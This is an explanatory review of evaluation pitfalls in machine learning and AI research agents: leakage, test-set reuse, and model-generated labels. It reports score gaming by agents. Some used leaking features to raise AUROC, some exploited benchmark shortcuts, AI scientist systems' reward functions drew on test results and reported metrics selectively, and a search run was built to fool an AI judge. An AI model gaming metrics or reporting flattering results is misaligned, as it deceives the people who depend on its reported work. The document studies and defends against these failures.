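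Language models, like forward selection, often chose leaking features. In September 2026, Bao and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GPT-6 Astra ten times each with a prompt to maximize AUROC, and both used leaking features in every run. When the prompt also required predictions at admission, with no later information, neither used leaking features in any of its ten runs. Ten runs are too few to rule out a true rate as high as 31%.

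The first prompt didn't specify when the prediction had to be made, so the agents violated no instruction. Bao and colleagues call this a misspecified objective and attribute no intent to the agents. Still, a person who knew the model's purpose would probably have asked about the timing, and Claude Fable 5.1 avoided the leaking features with either prompt in a separate chat test. In August, two older models had followed the explicit rule less often. A DeepSeek model still leaked in nine of ten runs and GPT-4o in four, though the full logs of those runs no longer exist.

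The one added rule worked much better here than BAITBENCH's warning did. This may be because the hospital rule gives a date that an agent can compare with each column, whereas the BAITBENCH warning relies on the agent to recognize a shortcut and give up a better score. The September models are also newer, which could also explain the difference. No experiment separates these explanations.

Column names may also help agents avoid leakage. Bao and colleagues gave a smaller local model the same data with disguised names, and it leaked in all five usable runs, compared with three of five with the original names. Five runs are far too few to show that names help, but "length of stay" is a strong hint that the column belongs to the end of a hospital visit. Clinicians haven't yet confirmed the study's labels for which features count as available.

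Columns that nobody thinks of as features can also reveal the target. *PaMIR* (2026), a collection of public data on loan defaults, automatically checks for defaults bunched in one part of the file, columns that identify individual rows, suspicious patterns of missing values, whole numbers whose divisibility reveals the target, and anything recorded after the loan's starting point. The audit admitted 19 datasets and rejected seven. Three of the seven appear in another published collection of credit data, so an agent can get a faulty dataset even from a respectable source.

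### Preparation before the split

Textbooks advise researchers to split the data before preparing it. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) measured the effect of five violations of that advice, using eight datasets, three kinds of model and five splits of each dataset. Sharma compared each faulty pipeline with a correct version on the same split, for a total of 600 comparisons.

| Fault | What crosses the split | Average change in AUROC, in points |
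|---|---|---|
| Target encoding on all data | Test labels, through category averages | +2.42 |
| Feature selection on all data | Test labels, through the choice of columns | +1.93 |
| Copies of 20% of test rows in training | Test rows with their labels | +1.52 |
| Scaling on all data | Averages and spreads of the features | −0.01 |
| Filling gaps with medians from all data | Medians of the features | −0.11 |

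The first three effects were statistically significant, and the faults behind them all let test labels into training. The last two were indistinguishable from zero. Those faults leaked only a few summary statistics about the features, which hardly change when the test rows are included.

Target encoding replaces a category, such as a postal code, with the average outcome of the rows in it. Sharma used categories assigned at random, so any gain had to come from the leak. If a category has *c* rows, a test row's own label makes up roughly 1/*c* of its encoded value. With logistic regression, the inflation shrank accordingly, from 5.87 points at about two rows per category to 2.87 at five and 0.61 at fifty.

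The effect of leakage also varied by model and dataset. Copied rows raised scores by 2.55 points for random forests, which are good at isolating individual cases, but by only 0.65 for logistic regression. Leaked feature selection added more for logistic regression (about 2.5 points) than for random forests (0.74). Target encoding added almost 10 points on a survey about extramarital affairs but nothing on a wine dataset where models without leakage were already nearly perfect.

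These results don't make all label-free preparation safe. Sharma cites theoretical work by Moscovich and Rosset showing that such steps can bias a score in either direction. Using the median is about the simplest way to fill in missing values. A method that estimates them from the other columns can carry much more information, especially if the outcome is among those columns. Filling in training and test data together was one of the errors behind the inflated civil war predictions that Kapoor and Narayanan reanalyzed. Sharma designed the added noise features and random categories to expose leaks, and the study didn't cover shared entities or overlapping time windows, which did far more damage in the experiments above.

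### Why score-seeking agents choose leaks unprompted

No one has to ask an agent to leak, and the agent doesn't need to intend it. Write the validation score of a candidate pipeline as

*S* = *Q* + *L*

where *Q* is its real quality and *L* is the inflation from leakage. An agent that keeps the candidate with the highest *S* selects for both. If candidates differ more in *L* than in *Q*, the winner will usually be a leaky one. In the financial study, repeated runs of the same Claude model on the same prompt typically differed in real quality by less than 0.03, while a random split often added over 0.2. Forward selection shows the same thing in its purest form, since it chose the leaking hospital variables with no idea what they meant.

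This selection can be part of an agent's working loop. BAITBENCH told agents to keep a change if it improved the public score and to undo it otherwise. An agent that followed these instructions would discard a legitimate model as soon as it tried the lookup and saw a higher public score. Within matched settings, runs that the judges flagged tended to have more changes marked as kept than unflagged runs did.

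Researchers look for a bug when a score drops, but they can miss an error that raises the score because it looks like progress. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026) describes this problem in language models that predict the next token. If a programming error lets later tokens influence earlier positions, training loss and validation scores improve, and the problem shows only when the model has to generate text without access to later tokens. By then, researchers may already have used the false scores to choose between designs.

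According to *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026), a language model asked to build a classifier will evaluate it on the test set because most of the examples it learned from do so. Learned examples are also a plausible explanation for the random splits in the financial study, although nobody in that study traced the splits to training data.

Agents also seem to cheat less when the task is easier to solve legitimately. Across the BAITBENCH tasks, the exploitation rate fell from 70.7% with 100 rows of data to 47.9% with 100,000, probably because larger datasets make the real signal easier to learn. The entity task didn't follow this trend, since the lookup remained the easiest way to get a high score at any size. In small preliminary trials of a different setup called autoresearch, where agents improve the training of a language model, the team saw no clear cheating, even after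 adding pressure and unrealistic targets. The team attributes this to clearer instructions and a stricter procedure, and also notes that in open-ended work there is always another small legitimate change to try.

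## Repeated selection on the same test set

A pipeline that uses test scores to choose which version to keep can report a score that is too high, even if it hides every test label, splits its data cleanly and uses only legitimate features. Suppose an agent trains the same model from 20 random seeds, scores all 20 on the test set and writes up the best. The agent never sees a label, but its choice of seed depends on the labels through the scores. The test set has served as a validation set, and no unused data remains to evaluate the chosen model. The same thing happens when a laboratory runs 20 projects and publishes only those that beat the record on a popular test.

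### The best of 150

Take a test with 500 items and a method whose true accuracy is 70%, meaning its average over all the items the test could have contained. The standard error, or typical distance between the score and the true accuracy, is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.0205

or about 2 points. Now suppose a pipeline tries 150 methods that all have a true accuracy of 70% and make their mistakes independently. The highest of 150 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.65 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner should score about 75.4%. On 500 fresh items, its expected score is 70% again.

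In practice the inflation is smaller because the methods all answer the same items. If the test happens to contain many easy items, all 150 scores rise together, which doesn't change which method scores highest. Only errors that differ between methods affect the selection. If the errors in any two methods' scores have correlation *ρ*, the expected inflation is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*).

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers in pairs and found that both were right or both were wrong on 85% of images on average. The figure would have been 62% if the models had made their mistakes independently. Two methods with accuracy *p* agree at a rate of 1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *ρ*), where *ρ* is the correlation between one being right and the other being right. With 70% accuracy and 85% agreement, *ρ* is about 0.64, and the winner's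 inflation falls from 5.4 points to 3.2.

| Equally good methods tried | 500 items, independent errors | 500 items, 85% agreement | 5,000 items, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 points | 1.9 points | 1.0 point |
| 150 | 5.4 points | 3.2 points | 1.7 points |
| 1,000 | 6.6 points | 4.0 points | 2.1 points |

An agent that makes small edits to one training script may produce variants that agree even more. At 95% agreement, the best of 150 would gain only 1.9 points.

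Methods usually differ in quality too, so part of the winner's lead is real. If true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points and errors are independent, the best of 150 should score about 7.6 points above the average method. About half of that lead would disappear on a fresh test set.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this effect on public leaderboards for language models. Their correction repeatedly redraws a smaller sample of test items to estimate how much luck affects the ranking. Across 14 benchmarks, it changed the top model's score by 0.09 to 3.86 points. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) calls the loss from such selection an "overfitting tax" and mentions agents that privately run many seeds and share only the best result.

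### How two AI scientist systems choose what to report

Luo and colleagues tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for this fault and three others. Both can take a project from an idea to a finished paper without human help. The team invented a task so that it could not have appeared in the systems' pretraining data. Each item is a row of colored shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether the row is accepted or rejected. A rule might require exactly three triangles, a red shape in fourth place and an even number of squares.

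The first experiment looked at whether the systems choose easy tests. The team gave each system a list of 20 datasets of varying difficulty under random names, with the best previous score on each, and asked it to choose four. Agent Laboratory made a choice in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those it took the first four on the list, regardless of the order. The AI Scientist v2 picked from the easiest of five difficulty levels 47.1% of the time when it saw the previous scores and 18.0% when it didn't. Neither system favored datasets on which its own method did well.

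To detect peeking, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. Even a method that applies the rule perfectly can then match only 80% or 70% of them, so a score clearly above that limit suggests the system used the flipped labels. In 20 runs each, Agent Laboratory exceeded the limit once, by one point, and The AI Scientist v2 did so five times, including three scores of 100%. The team traced these scores to systems that had used only part of the data or made up their own, and found no peeking, but the check can't rule out smaller leaks. Several Agent Laboratory runs scored about 50%, and a run like that could have copied 3,000 of the 10,000 test labels and still scored below 70%.

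In the third experiment, Luo and colleagues gave the systems two equally reasonable metrics, one that gave more weight to items with many shapes and one that favored items with many colors. They then added label noise that lowered one metric more than the other. When the instructions listed the shape metric first, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric in all 20 runs, even when it had the lower score. When the color metric came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 often reported both, but in 30% to 60% of runs, depending on the setting, it replaced them with something else, such as F1. The researchers concluded that the choices were arbitrary and found no evidence of deliberate misuse.

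The fourth experiment did find a bias toward good test results. Both systems use an internal reward function to decide which experiment to develop or report, and this function is given the test results. The team took 20 projects and picked five candidate experiments from each that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test results. They then reversed the test results, so that the candidate with the best validation result had the worst test result, and ran the reward function 200 times on each version.

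| System | Candidate selected | Original test results | Reversed test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Best on validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory | Worst on validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Best on validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Worst on validation | 0.0% | 49.0% |

If the reward functions had not used the test results, the two columns would be about the same. The reversal had a larger effect on The AI Scientist v2, which may be because it compares all five candidates at once, while Agent Laboratory rates them one at a time.

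The experiment doesn't show how many points this bias adds to a real paper. Validation and test results rarely point in opposite directions, and the test set was large. Choosing the best of five equally good candidates at 70% accuracy adds about half a point with 10,000 test items and 2.4 points with 500. Readers would struggle to spot the selection in either case, since Luo and colleagues' automated auditor did far better with logs and code than with the paper alone.

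### When each attempt builds on the last score

The calculation for 150 methods assumes somebody chose them all before seeing any scores. An agent usually looks at a score before deciding what to try next, which can inflate the best score much more.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on contest leaderboards that requires no model. The attacker submits random answers to a set of yes-or-no questions, keeps the submissions that score at least 50%, and then submits their majority vote. On average, the kept submissions match the correct answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines their small advantages. With 4,000 questions and 1,000 random submissions, the best single submission should score about 52.6%, while the majority vote should score about 61%. On any other questions, the vote would be right half the time.

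For *k* methods chosen in advance and *n* test items, the error grows roughly as √(log *k* / *n*). If the choice of methods depends on earlier test results, the error can grow far faster, as √(*k* / *n*).

Ordinary analysis can cause the same problem without an attacker. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulated analyst with 10,000 training records, 10,000 held-out records and 10,000 candidate features. The labels were coin flips, so any classifier's true accuracy was 50%. The analyst kept features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its accuracy on the held-out records was over 63%.

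### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to publish a new score only when it is clearly better than the last. Their algorithm, the Ladder, uses losses between 0 and 1, where lower is better:

1. Set the best loss so far, *R*₀, to infinity and choose a step size *η*, such as 0.01.
2. When submission *t* arrives, compute its loss on the hidden labels.
3. If the loss is lower than *R*ₜ₋₁ by more than *η*, round it to the nearest multiple of *η* and publish it as the new best, *R*ₜ.
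4. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

The published loss can fall only about 1/*η* times, and between those falls the agent learns only that it hasn't improved enough. The number of possible feedback histories is therefore small, which limits how closely an agent can fit its submissions to the test items. However the agent chooses its submissions, the probability that *R*ₜ differs from the true loss of the best submission so far by more than *ε* + *η* is at most

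exp(−2*ε*²*n* + (1/*η* + 2) log(4*t*/*η*) + 1)

With a suitable step size, the error after *k* submissions is on the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3). This error grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, whereas the attack makes an ordinary leaderboard's error grow with the square root of that number.

This worst-case guarantee is very weak for small tests. With 500 items, 150 submissions and 95% confidence, the formula limits the error only to about 42 points. Blum and Hardt also designed a version that sets the step size automatically, using the standard error of the difference between a new submission and the best one so far. They describe its significance test as a heuristic. This version held up well against their attack, and on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest it produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own system.

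### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues wanted to answer many kinds of questions about held-out data, not only which submission is best. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, takes a question such as "what is this model's accuracy?" and compares the answer on the training set with the answer on the holdout:

1. Choose a tolerance *T* and a budget *B*.
2. For each question, compute both answers and add random noise to the tolerance.
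3. If the answers differ by less than the noisy tolerance, return the training answer.
4. If they differ by more, return the holdout answer with noise added, and reduce *B* by one.
5. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any single record can affect what an algorithm releases. An analyst who can learn very little about individual holdout records can't fit a model closely to them. Dwork and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − *β*, all answers to *m* questions are within *τ* of the truth until *B* of the questions have overfitted the training set. The holdout has to contain on the order of

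(ln(*m*/*β*)/*τ*²) × min{*B*, √(*B* ln(ln(*m*/*β*)/*τ*))}

records. The number of questions can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number that overfit grows more slowly than its square.

The proof's constants are so large that it requires far more records than most tests have. With 150 questions, a tolerance of 5 points, 95% confidence and the smallest possible budget, it requires almost 6 million. In the coin-flip simulation, 10,000 records were enough to prevent the false 63%, but Dwork and colleagues used much less noise than the proof requires, so the theorem doesn't cover those settings.

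### Whether research agents meet the assumptions

Both guarantees allow hundreds of submissions, even from a dishonest agent, provided the agent has no other access to the hidden data. Neither guarantee applies if the agent's environment contains a file with the labels or its pretraining text includes a copy of the test. In Luo and colleagues' two systems, the reward function received raw test results, so a Ladder would have helped only if it had replaced that feedback. The theorem for the Ladder and the bound above for Thresholdout also require test items drawn independently from the population that the claim is about. A test set with several recordings of one person or overlapping financial windows violates this requirement.

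If each team has its own Ladder, Blum and Hardt must assume that nobody uses several accounts, and running agents in parallel can break that assumption. Ten agents that share their findings are effectively one participant with ten accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that *M* accounts require on the order of *M* times as many test items for the same accuracy. A laboratory can avoid this by having all the agents submit to a single Ladder, since Blum and Hardt's theorem allows any strategy for choosing submissions.

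Thresholdout works less well for modern models. A large network may get nearly every training item right and do much worse on the holdout, so almost every submission uses up some of the budget. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also notes that the number of bad hypotheses the method can handle is limited to about the square of the holdout's size. Dwork and colleagues' proof allows the first estimate to come from a source other than the training score, so a laboratory could use the score on a separate, visible validation set instead.

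Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested a stricter version of the Ladder with research agents. Claude Opus developed models for eight tasks, including image classification and language modeling. After each submission, the agent learned only whether it had beaten its previous best. On all eight tasks, these agents did as well as or slightly better on separate holdout data than agents that saw full scores.

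With one bit of feedback, the guarantee is also much tighter. At the *j*-th improvement, the error is at most

*ε*ⱼ = √(ln(2*N*ⱼ/*δ*ⱼ) / 2*n*)

where *N*ⱼ counts the ways in which the first *j* improvements could fall among the allowed submissions, and *δ*ⱼ is the accepted chance of failure. With 5,000 items, 50 submissions and no more than seven improvements, the bound reaches 4.7 points at the seventh. Allowing 500 submissions would raise it only to about 6 points, so hundreds of attempts are affordable if few of them count as improvements. The size of the test matters more. With 500 items and 50 submissions, the bound is about 15 points.

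For the five classification tasks, Bertran and colleagues used a sharper formula, which gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points. The actual gaps between validation and holdout accuracy were 0.0 to 1.9 points.

### Validation-to-test gaps in agent search

Agents competing in MLE-bench's old Kaggle contests don't see the official test results while they work, so they choose their final submission by a validation score, often one they computed themselves. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) studied how such agents search for solutions in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*. A later paper from an overlapping team at Meta reported that choosing the final submission by test score rather than validation score would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. This figure overstates what better validation could achieve, because choosing by test score also picks submissions that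 were lucky on the test.

The later paper, *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), investigated the cause of the gap on 30 of the contests. When agents made their own data splits and reported their own scores, performance peaked early and then declined. The team replaced these self-made splits and self-reported scores with a fixed division of the labeled data. Agents trained on 80%, a separate program scored their attempts on a hidden 10%, and the last 10% served only to choose the final submission. This change raised the average percentile rank on the Kaggle leaderboards by 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72, and performance kept improving over that time.

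Earlier work had attributed the decline to overfitting on the validation data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested this by using the data that had guided the search to choose the final submission, which worked almost as well as using the untouched 10%. They concluded that the main problem had been noise, as agents kept solutions that had scored well because of a lucky split. In one case, a bug produced perfect validation scores on any split.

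The best-of-many arithmetic helps explain this. When each candidate is scored on its own split, luck varies more between candidates and has more influence on which one wins. A fixed split makes the comparison fairer even if nobody hides the labels. The new procedure also hid the labels and took scoring away from the agents, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the three changes. Some gap remained, since choosing by test score would still have gained about 4 percentile points after 24 hours.

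*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 18 research tasks, uses a similar separation. Agents see only validation results for 100 steps. The framework then takes the version with the best validation score and tests it once.

### Why reuse often does less harm than theory allows

Researchers have reused some popular tests for years with less damage than the worst-case formulas allow. Bertran and colleagues review the evidence. When Recht and colleagues built new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, accuracy fell, but models that did better on the old tests generally did better on the new ones too. Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle contests and found little sign of substantial overfitting.

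The similarity between models is part of the explanation. Mania and colleagues calculated how many models researchers could score on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with at most a 5% risk that any score was off by more than one percentage point. The standard calculation allows 257,397 models chosen in advance, and accounting for the models' similarity allows about four times as many. Blum and Hardt suggest another reason, which is that researchers who check only whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are already using something like the Ladder.

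Bertran and colleagues propose that good methods can be described briefly. They had one agent summarize a successful strategy in 32 tokens and gave the summary to a new agent that had the training data but no access to the validation set. The new agent matched the original, within a 5% margin, at 38 of 41 stages. A 32-token summary can carry only a little information about particular validation items. The formal bound on overfitting is still loose, at about 20 points for 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 and a validation set of 5,000 items.

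These results don't make it safe to select repeatedly on a 500-item test. The smallest validation sets in Bertran and colleagues' study had 5,000 items. At that size, even the best of 150 independent methods would gain only about 1.7 points by chance. The ImageNet and CIFAR-10 results also mainly concern rankings, which can hold even when the reported accuracy, or the claimed gain over an older method, is too high.

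The agents also overfitted when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation data itself and told them to maximize the validation score at all costs, sometimes with smaller validation sets or added label noise. At 38 of 102 stages, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. New agents given 128-token summaries failed to reproduce the validation result at all 38 of those stages, and at only 6 of the other 64. This suggests that having a new agent try to reproduce a suspicious result from a short summary is a useful check, although the overfitting here was extreme and the check might miss milder cases.

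## Model-generated labels used as ground truth

A clean split between training and test data and a single use of the test set make a score reliable only if the labels are correct. Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so many pipelines use labels from a language model instead. If the system being tested makes the same mistakes as that model, the pipeline counts those mistakes as correct answers.

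### How a model's answer becomes the target

An agent can fill gaps in a label column with a model's answers, or relabel a whole dataset because the old labels look noisy. Afterward the file still has one value per row in a column called "label", and the script that computes accuracy treats them all the same. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) call this the imputation approach and warn that any bias in the predictions carries over into the conclusions. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most pipelines that use AI judges either treat their outputs as ground truth or apply only rule-of-thumb corrections.

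Filtering is harder to notice because every label that remains may come from a person. Suppose people have labeled 1,000 items correctly, and an agent keeps only the 800 that a model labels the same way. That model scores 100% on the filtered set. A closely related model that was right on 750 of the original items, including 740 of the 800 kept, rises from 75% to 92.5%. An unrelated model that was right on 80% of the original items, and whose mistakes are independent of the filter, stays at about 80%.

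*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) discloses that a model produced most of its ground-truth scores. Experts scored 15 of the 54 items in its test suite for judging code quality, and a model calibrated on those 15 scores scored the other 39. The paper notes that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with a model. Every agent and judge in the study also came from a single model family.

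### When agreement overstates accuracy

With two possible answers, a model agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong. Write *e*(model) and *e*(label) for their error rates and *e*(both wrong) for the share of items on which both err. Adding the two error rates counts the shared errors twice, so both are right on 1 − *e*(model) − *e*(label) + *e*(both wrong) of the items. Adding the items on which both are wrong gives

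agreement = 1 − *e*(model) − *e*(label) + 2 · *e*(both wrong)

The model's true accuracy is 1 − *e*(model), so agreement exceeds accuracy by 2 · *e*(both wrong) − *e*(label). Agreement is higher than accuracy exactly when the model is wrong on more than half of the mislabeled items.

Suppose 80% of the labels are right. Model A is 70% accurate, and on 18% of the items both it and the label are wrong. Model B is 80% accurate, and its errors are independent of the labels' errors, so both it and the label are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of the items.

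| Per 100 items | Model A | Model B | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 70 | 80 | 100 |
| Matches with a correct label | 68 | 64 | 80 |
| Matches with a wrong label | 18 | 4 | 0 |
| Score against the labels | 86 | 68 | 80 |

Model A is the worse model, but it wins by 18 points and even beats a perfect model because it shares the labels' errors and the other model doesn't. If every model's errors were independent of the labels' errors, 20% label noise would shrink the differences between models to 60% of their true size but leave the ranking unchanged.

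Better models can score worse. Suppose every model in a comparison is right wherever the labels are right, so the models differ only on the wrongly labeled items. Then *e*(both wrong) equals *e*(model), the agreement is 1 − *e*(label) + *e*(model), and each point of real improvement lowers the score by a point. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that the ranking then reverses completely. They also scored the ten leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, using answers from Llama 3 70B as the key. Llama 3 70B is right on 79% of the questions, and with its answers as the key, the models' order changed substantially but didn't reverse.

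With more than two options, the model and the label can both be wrong and still disagree. If they pick the same wrong answer in a share *s* of the cases where both are wrong, the last term becomes (1 + *s*) · *e*(both wrong), and the score is too high when the model errs on more than 1/(1 + *s*) of the wrongly labeled items. With four options and random mistakes, *s* is 1/3 and the threshold is 75%. The threshold falls toward 50% as models choose the same wrong answer more often.

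### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that are both wrong give the same answer, using two public leaderboards. On Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, the share averaged 60%, which would put the threshold at 62.5%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Wrong options are rarely equally tempting, so some of this overlap may reflect the questions more than similarities between the models, but it affects a score the same way whatever the cause.

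Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the team accounted for company, architecture and size. The team then used the answers of each provider's best model as an answer key. Each key inflated the scores of models less accurate than the one that produced it, especially those from the same provider. It lowered the scores of more accurate models, because they got no credit for correct answers where the key was wrong.

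Raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity because two accurate models agree on most items anyway. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with

*κ* = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp)

where *c*_obs is the observed agreement and *c*_exp is the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracies. In the example above, Model A agrees with the labels on 86% of items when 62% would be expected, so *κ* is 0.63. For Model B the two figures are equal and *κ* is zero. The full version also uses the probabilities that models assign to each option. Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that *κ* rises with capability, even between models from different developers.

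They also report a real case in which a judge model scored the worse of two models higher. Qwen2.5-72B, grading from its own knowledge, marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, graded with an answer key, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and Llama-3.1-70B got 51%. Because the formats differ, the gaps between the two sets of scores don't measure exactly how much the judge inflated them.

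A natural precaution is to take the labels from another company's model. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this may help less than expected. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, both accept the same false claim at a rate of

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* · √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) · √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

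If two models have error rates of 10% and 5% on false claims and err independently, both will be wrong on 0.5% of those claims. A correlation of 0.25 between their errors raises that to 2.1%. The shared error rate is the product of the two error rates plus an amount that grows with the correlation, so switching to a less closely related model can leave it unchanged if that model is also less accurate. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on five datasets, partly by training simple classifiers to read a verdict from each model's internal activations. With one kind of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of those verdicts from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

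Some shared errors can be detected without human labels. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. The check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' text answers, after the team adjusted for a tendency to say yes.

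Majority votes have the same weakness. For *k* voters whose errors have an average correlation *ρ*, the number of independent voters they are worth is about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which makes them equivalent to 2.2 independent models. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions.

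Mixing strong and weak models reduces the correlation between their errors more than mixing models from different companies does. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), leading models from different providers compared pairs of answers, and their errors had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as between models in the Gemini family. The correlation between a leading model and a smaller open-weight one was 0.07. But the leading models were more accurate on that test, so including weaker models also adds errors.

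The amount of error that models share depends heavily on the subject. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that four models from different families were unanimously wrong on none of 530 mathematics problems and on 6 of 198 graduate-level science questions, and it counts only four of the six as genuine shared errors. In one of the six, all four models gave an energy per mole while the answer key gave it per gram. Unanimous labels may be good enough for problems like these. Models share much more error in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites earlier work in which correlations among human forecasters were typically 0.1 to 0.3.

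### The dispute over relevance labels

Search engine researchers have debated model labels longer and more concretely than most other researchers. To test a search engine, they need a collection of documents, a set of queries, and labels showing which documents are relevant to each query. NIST has collected such labels from trained assessors for decades at its yearly evaluation, TREC. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) described several ways to divide this work between people and models, and included a small trial of model labels.

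*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) makes the strongest case for full automation. The researchers used UMBRELA, an open tool that uses GPT-4o to grade each passage's relevance from 0 to 3, on 77 sets of search results from 19 teams at TREC 2024. They had collected the queries shortly before the deadline, so the model was unlikely to have seen labels for them. For 27 queries, NIST assessors labeled the passages without any help from a model. The researchers then compared how the systems ranked under the model's labels and under the assessors' labels, using Kendall's *τ*, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. It was 0.89 when systems were scored by nDCG@20, which rewards placing relevant passages near the top of the first 20 results, and 0.94 when the score covered 100 results.

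Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA can replace human assessors for ranking systems. They found that showing the assessors UMBRELA's grades, or using it to discard passages beforehand, did not bring the rankings closer to the fully manual ones. UMBRELA graded more generously than the assessors, but it was not always wrong when they disagreed. For a query about cancer rates on "the east coast", a NIST assessor gave top marks to a passage about people of Eastern European Jewish heritage, which UMBRELA marked irrelevant. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) cites work by Thomas and colleagues in which model labels were about as good as those of TREC assessors and much better than those of crowd workers.

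Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, largely accept the overall correlation but object to the conclusion. A researcher with a new method usually needs to compare it with the best existing systems, and among the top 20 systems *τ* was only 0.51, meaning that the two sets of labels ranked 24% of the pairs of systems in opposite order. Some of this drop is expected because strong systems have similar scores, there were only 27 queries, and two human assessors might also disagree. Upadhyay and colleagues did not have a second set of human labels for the same queries, so it is unknown how much of the disagreement comes from the model.

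The result of a run built to exploit the automatic labels is harder to dismiss. The team collected the top results from 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o grade them and compare the best ones in pairs, and submitted the resulting ranking. The run placed fifth under UMBRELA's labels and 28th under the human labels. The team did not use UMBRELA's own prompt, so keeping that prompt secret would not have prevented this.

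Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every search system used UMBRELA to reorder its results as a last step. This consistently improved the systems according to the human labels. But when UMBRELA also supplied the labels, twelve systems scored above 0.95, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 under the human labels. Among the top 60 systems, *τ* fell to 0.63. It was −0.40 among the top five, although five systems make only ten pairs, of which seven were reversed. The simulation used the same labels for reordering and scoring, so it shows the worst case. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) repeats the demonstration and calls the problem circularity.

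Systems related to the labeler also benefit. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) found that AI labelers significantly favor search systems that use language models to rank results. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) used eight ranking models from three families as labelers. Each tended to score itself highest and models from its own family next. For example, RankLLaMA-7B ranked itself first and the 13B version second, while the 13B version reversed that order.

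Human labels are incomplete, which is one reason researchers want models to fill in the gaps. In Meng and colleagues' study, assessors had judged about 97% of the top ten results from the RankLLaMA systems on the 2021 collection but only 71% to 78% of those from Rank1, a newer family. Meng and colleagues think that many of the unjudged results were relevant and that Rank1's score based on human labels is therefore too low. But if Rank1 filled in the missing labels, its score would depend on how it had labeled its own results.

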